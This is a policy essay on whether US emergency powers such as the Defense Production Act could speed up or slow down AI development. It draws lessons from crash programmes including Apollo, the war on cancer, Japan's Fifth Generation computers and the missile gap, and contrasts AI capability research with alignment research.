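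The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the emergency law with the widest reach over business, lets presidents freeze assets and block transactions in response to threats that come largely from abroad. Biden invoked it in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and restricted American investment in them. In his order on AI that October, he used an earlier emergency, declared over foreign hacking, to seek reports on foreign customers who rented American computing power to train large models. A president could probably use the same law to cut off more foreign developers, but it would be a poor basis for controlling an American company's research at home.

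A president doesn't need to declare an emergency to use Title I of the Defense Production Act. Declaring one mainly loosens the limits on Title III funding. Normally the president must notify Congress before making loans or guarantees of more than $50 million under the Act, and larger purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress. In a declared emergency, the president can waive the notice requirement for loans and guarantees and some of the conditions on purchases and subsidies. Officials have already combined the Act with emergency powers for energy. A budget record in OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* cites both the Act and the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 as grounds for moving money to the Department of Energy.

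A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under that rule, Hegseth could not have relied on the Act alone to threaten Anthropic. This might not have been much of an obstacle, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

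### Using the powers to speed AI up or slow it down

The best argument for using the Act is that it already exists. A new law takes months or years, while a president could issue a priority order within days of an alarming discovery. The government's legal case is strongest when it wants an existing product sooner, so officials could probably demand computing time from a cloud company, at the usual price, to test dangerous models. That would give Hammond's government scientists some private computing power they would otherwise struggle to afford. But TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, where an American priority order does not apply. Officials could put government orders first in line for Nvidia's existing supply, but could not make TSMC produce more.

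The same powers would be at least as useful to a president who wanted to win an AI race. The DX rating proposed by the 2024 commission would put AI projects ahead of other buyers, and an allocation order might go further and pool the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

The Act could in principle be used to slow AI down. The Commerce Department's regulations allow an allocation order to require a company to stop production or stop using its facilities for a particular purpose, which could include a large training run. But the president would have to argue that stopping the run served the national defence, under a law that Congress passed to increase production. A judge would probably find it easier to uphold an order to build a data centre than an order to leave one idle. Advocates of a halt who ask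 for emergency powers may therefore mainly help a president speed up the AI race they oppose.

The Anthropic dispute also shows that officials can use such powers against safety limits a company has set for itself. Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably reply that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses its tools. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set those rules, since a law about production provides no useful rules for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

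Political favouritism is also a danger with the Act's funding. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes recent support for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim support a strong Act, but warned during the Anthropic dispute that using it against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that keeps it in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress must regularly vote to renew the Act.

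Emergency powers also tend to last. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president renewed it. It would be especially hard to say when the danger from AI had passed, since a company can always train a more capable model. The bill before the U.S. Congress would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. That is long enough to respond to a sudden crisis but far too short for the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

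## Crash programmes that failed or answered a mistaken threat

Even with every emergency power, a president could spend the money on a programme that fails. People who argue from past programmes rarely mention those that missed their goals, or those that beat a rival who turned out not to be competing.

### What successes alone cannot show

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases to study because of how they turned out. Anyone who studies only successful crash programmes cannot tell how often such programmes succeed, because that depends on how many failed. They may also credit the successes to a feature that the failures shared. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 64 programmes.

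| Kind of programme (invented numbers) | Succeeded | Failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One powerful leader and a firm deadline | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Neither | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| All programmes | 16 | 48 | 25% |

In this example, three quarters of the 16 successes had both a powerful leader and a firm deadline, but so did three quarters of the failures, so they made no difference. Someone who read only about the successes might well recommend both, and wouldn't learn that most of the programmes failed.

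Figures are scarce, and nobody can yet say how often crash programmes work. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023), in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, describe three large government missions that they consider failed or overrated, and say they don't mean to generalise from those three alone. They are right to be careful, because collecting only failures biases a sample just as collecting only successes does. The book their paper appears in also includes a review of evaluations of 49 other missions, which is closer to a fair sample, though it leaves out any mission that nobody evaluated. Comparing some famous successes with some failures at least gives an idea of what the failures lacked.

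### Apollo and the problems it could not solve

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. NASA did it in July 1969. According to *Reflections on the Moon*, a Physics Today editorial written just afterwards, a reasonable bookmaker would once have put the odds against it at a thousand to one. The programme cost $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars, according to the history website Bunk, and at its peak NASA's spending as a share of the economy was twice the Manhattan Project's.

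Apollo's cost was controversial. Shortly before the launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought as many as 150 people, many from poor Black families, to tell NASA's head, Thomas Paine, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* quotes Paine as replying that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child’s play". The historian Neil Maher told the journalist Niiler that Apollo divided Americans between those who thought it would energise the country and those who thought it a huge waste.

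Yet *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) credits Apollo with a political consensus rarely seen outside war. Both accounts can be true, because the protesters had no power over NASA's budget and no powerful American stood to lose from a successful landing.

The economist Richard Nelson tried to explain Paine's contrast in *The Moon and the Ghetto*, a 1977 book about why a country that could reach the moon couldn't give many of its citizens safety, health and good schools. As Issues in Science and Technology summarises the argument, the people involved in Apollo largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea how to do it, and could easily tell what worked. Engineers could improve on rockets that already flew. But people disagree about what causes poverty and what would count as solving it, and a programme to end it needs the cooperation of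 millions of people with their own plans.

California had already tried using space-age methods on social problems in the 1960s, when it hired aerospace companies to study matters such as waste and crime. The waste team proposed a central authority with almost dictatorial powers, ignoring the separate interests of the state's counties and cities.

The idea has survived such disappointments. In *Mission Economy* (2021), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments could tackle problems such as climate change with Apollo's methods. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, describes her diagrams as placing an ambitious goal, such as defeating cancer, above a jumble of boxes and arrows. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* is more sympathetic to her call for active government, but says she doesn't explain how the moonshot model could overcome the differences Nelson described.

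In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), Nelson returned to why know-how grows so unevenly, arguing that progress depends above all on being able to try a change, get a clear result quickly, and reproduce that result elsewhere. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel before anyone built the aeroplane. Education researchers often find a method that works in one school but can't reproduce the result in another, because they can't describe exactly what the first teacher did or control what happens in the children's homes.

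Nelson calls heavy spending on better practice "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money" where understanding is weak. But he makes an exception where experiments give clear answers, because people can then make steady progress without much theory. Sailors, for example, learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is easy to specify and the sailors visibly got better.

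The government was also effectively the only customer for both the bomb and the moon landing, as Mowery, Nelson and Martin point out in *Technology policy and global warming*. Clean energy, by contrast, has to suit millions of buyers who already own something that works, and it threatens established industries. They think American agricultural research is a better model. The federal government and the states paid for it together, and local universities and research stations adapted it to their own soils and crops. Many studies found high returns on that money.

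### The war on cancer

Cancer researchers and campaigners used the moonshot as a model almost as soon as it was over. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, said "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the moon. In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", according to *National Cancer Act of 1971*. Henrekson and colleagues write that the target was a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary.

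In his *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* (1971), Nixon said he wanted a new programme with its own budget and a director who answered to him. The law he signed that December instead gave more authority to the existing National Cancer Institute. It also provided for 15 new research centres and a three-person panel to report to the president on progress. The Nixon Foundation's *Nixon Devotes Nationwide Effort to Finding Cancer Cure* (2015) gives the approved funding as $400 million for fiscal 1972, rising by $100 million a year until 1974, which totals $1.5 billion over three years.

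Some scientists had warned that the comparison was wrong. Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer research institute at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Biologists knew little about what made a cell cancerous. A large share of the budget reportedly went to researchers looking for viruses that cause cancer. At the end of 1976 there was still no cure. In 1992, 68 prominent scientists said publicly that the programme had failed to stop cancer cases or deaths from rising.

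The difficulty remained even as the institute's budget rose from $3.3 billion in 2000 to $5.1 billion in 2010. Henrekson and colleagues complain that the share for prevention fell from 11 to 7 percent over the same decade, so spending on it stayed at about $360 million. They think that many researchers and companies had a stake in treatments, and that prevention would have been a better investment.

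Later assessments are more favourable. The National Cancer Institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act* concedes that the biology of more than 100 types of cancer proved far more complex than anyone had imagined, but considers the legislators' vision of faster research and better treatment "largely realized". The institute is not a neutral judge, because the law enlarged it. But even Henrekson and colleagues accept that the programme led to substantial advances in basic research.

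Patients have also benefited. Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues (2026), in *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries*, cite the American Cancer Society's announcement in January 2026 that 70 percent of cancer patients now survive at least five years. Survival rates can improve just because doctors find tumours earlier, so death rates are better evidence. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer among American men fell by about 4.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2024. That is a total fall of roughly 40 percent, though much of it comes from people giving up smoking rather than from new treatments. But cancer is still far from beaten. Lara and Hershman (2026), in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, expect more than 2.1 million new American cases in 2026, and note that breast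 cancer is becoming more common, especially in women under 50.

The war on cancer therefore failed as a crash programme but did much better as a long research effort. Its successes came one disease at a time. Nelson observed in 2002 that doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but still struggled to cure breast and prostate cancer. This progress helped patients, but nobody could have planned for it to arrive by 1976.

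### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project was itself a national AI programme. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began it in 1982 after three years of study, and set up a research institute with Japanese companies. Officials wanted to overtake Western computing and to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' inventions.

The project's official statement, *Aim of the Project*, proposes basing future computing on logical inference from stored knowledge. A programmer would give the computer facts and rules and let it deduce the answers. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it could deduce that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Many processors would work on such deductions at once. The designers hoped that people could eventually tell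 the machine what they wanted and let it work out how to do it.

The Fifth Generation project was small but very ambitious. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives its budget as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and says it employed around 100 young engineers. Apollo cost about 60 times as much, even before allowing for inflation.

Japan's Fifth Generation project missed many of its goals and did not produce technology that the country's computer industry wanted, according to a June 1992 New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics had called it too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to reach its grand goals.

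The New York Times blamed how quickly computing had changed. The plan seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry was heading in a different direction, and Japan's patience, usually an advantage, had kept the researchers on the plan. NASA's goal of reaching the moon stayed the same while it built its rockets, whereas a government that sets out to build a particular kind of computer has to guess what people will want a decade later and which method will provide it.

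Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation project point out that it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the original plan its most valuable part, because officials gathered the leading experts, collected the best information from around the world and built a consensus on the future. The experts were right that computers would need many processors working together. But AI later advanced mainly by training networks on large amounts of data, not by giving machines logical rules. Despite their careful planning, the experts had chosen the wrong method for AI, and the project had no second method to fall back on, whereas Groves had one when his separation plants ran into trouble.

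The project also alarmed the United States, though Japan never gained the lead that Americans feared. Partly to meet the Japanese challenge, American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines, including tanks that could steer themselves.

### Two rivals who were not racing as supposed

American officials had made more dangerous mistakes of this kind before. German scientists had discovered fission, and physicists who had fled Hitler assumed that Germany was well ahead in building a bomb. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and factories needed the labour and materials for other weapons. By one account Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, also could not rule out that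 a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Some research continued, but Germany had started nothing on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

American officials similarly misjudged the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

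As a young analyst at RAND, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked 70-hour weeks on preventing a surprise attack. He did not join the generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect from it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 Ellsberg learned of a new secret estimate that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40.

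In both cases the United States sped up a dangerous technology to keep pace with a programme that did not exist on the scale it feared. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on threats to humanity, suggested in 2022 that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and that the missile gap brought the build-up of long-range missiles forward by about five years, though both figures are speculative. The United States had tried and failed to launch a long-range missile in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success, so fear of a missile gap cannot have started the American programme. It more plausibly explains why the United States built so many missiles so quickly.

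Americans also underestimated a rival when they expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build its first atomic bomb. It took four. A list of races that began by mistake is as selective as a list of successful crash programmes, so it cannot show whether governments usually overestimate their rivals.

### Belfield's warning, and the reply to it

Belfield used both episodes to warn people worried about AI. He could imagine well-meaning researchers becoming convinced that a careless or hostile rival had a real chance of reaching AGI first, and supporting an all-out national effort to beat it. If the rival was not racing, they would mainly have helped bring forward a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

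He found the atmosphere at RAND uncomfortably familiar. The analysts were clever, worked long hours, enjoyed blunt arguments and believed they understood a danger to the world better than generals or presidents. Access to secrets made them more confident and harder to correct. The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but other officials sidelined their views. The estimate that disproved the gap was so highly classified that few people could use it to argue for restraint.

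Belfield therefore advised checking that a race exists before joining it, treating demands for secrecy with suspicion, and keeping the influence that experts have while a government still needs their help. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists objected only after they had finished their work.

His critics reply that this relies on hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. Belfield largely agrees that the original decisions were defensible. His stronger complaint is that both programmes continued after the facts came in. The Allies learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and American leaders learned in 1961 that they were far ahead in missiles. By then many people's jobs, careers and plans depended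 on the programmes continuing.

The reply is sound for 1941 but weaker for AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that racing always prevents defeat but does 1 point of harm, counting both money and danger, whether or not the rival is racing. Holding back does 10 points of harm if the rival is racing and none otherwise. Racing is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival is racing is above 10 percent, and a physicist in 1941 could easily have put the chance of a German programme higher than that. But someone who thinks a race to superintelligence could itself end in catastrophe must count that risk as part of the harm. If racing does 6 points of harm, the chance has to be above 60 percent, so a more dangerous technology requires stronger evidence that the rival is racing.

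China's position in 2026 differs from both precedents. The competition in AI is real, and outsiders can measure much of it. Germany had no bomb industry, whereas Chinese companies train powerful AI models and release many of them for anyone to download. Foreign researchers can test those models, but outsiders could not test Khrushchev's missiles. American officials in 1957 also feared that they were behind, while American companies now lead in AI.

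China's intentions are less clear. The October 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. A company's wish to sell a better model doesn't prove that there is a national programme to dominate the world, but China could have a programme that isn't visible. Belfield suggested watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, large orders of chips and unusual government spending.

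Even good intelligence would help only if officials were willing to act on it. A national AI project that began from fear of China could set a date to review whether China was racing. The reviewers could have access to secret estimates and no stake in the project's budget. Neither the Manhattan Project nor the missile programme had a review like this.

### Where AI capability and alignment fall

ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes three tests that Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, proposed in 2008 for whether research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. First, the technology itself must produce most of the benefit, as a vaccine does even in a badly run health system. Second, people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial standards. Third, researchers should be improving something that already works,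 not still looking for the problem's basic causes. The table uses the last two tests and adds one for reliable experiments, which Nelson considers very important.

| Effort | Clear sign of success | Known principles or a working method | Quick, reliable tests along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Mostly | First bombs within three years |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Landing in 1969 |
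| War on cancer | For individual cancers | For a few cancers | Often slow | No cure by 1976; gradual gains since |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | Of the machines, but not of future demand | Missed many of its goals |
| More capable AI | For particular tasks | Yes, though poorly understood | Yes | Rapid progress, mostly by companies |
| Aligning superintelligence | No | Disputed | Only on weaker systems | Unknown |

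Work on more capable AI mostly resembles the programmes that succeeded. Developers don't fully understand why their methods work, but they can train a model, measure how well it writes software or proves theorems, and try again. Sailors were in much the same position when they used limes against scurvy without knowing why they worked. A crash programme could therefore probably speed up AI, whether or not that would be wise.

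Alignment is closer to cancer research in 1971. Researchers can run experiments on today's models, and some methods make those models behave better, so they have more to work with than Spiegelman thought cancer researchers had. If someone found a method that worked on superintelligence, it might also pass the first of Sarewitz and Nelson's tests, because a developer could build it into the model and users would not need to do anything. But it would be hard to know that the method worked. Nelson argues that laboratory research is powerful only when results in a controlled setting reliably predict what happens outside it, and alignment tests on weaker models may not meet that condition.

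For problems that fail the tests, Sarewitz, quoted by ASU News, advises governments to present research as a search for basic knowledge that may succeed only in the long run and has "a significant chance of failure". That is a reason to fund alignment research steadily and in many places, as with American agricultural research, without promising a solution by a set year or letting the funding depend on alarm. Mowery and colleagues show that federal spending on energy research rose after the oil crises to more than $10 billion a year around 1980, then fell below $6 billion by the middle of the decade, in 1992 dollars.

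Every developer of a sufficiently powerful model would also have to use the method, including those who found it expensive or inconvenient. NASA didn't need anyone else to adopt its rockets. A government programme that solved alignment would still need laws, treaties or low costs to get the solution adopted.

Partial success in alignment would be less useful than it was in cancer research. A treatment that cures one kind of tumour saves people who have it, even if other kinds stay incurable. Methods that align weaker models are useful too, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Bensinger and colleagues believe, a method that fails on the first superintelligent system could lead to everyone's death. A government that funded an alignment programme would therefore need to decide in advance what to do if companies were ready to build superintelligence before the researchers had finished.
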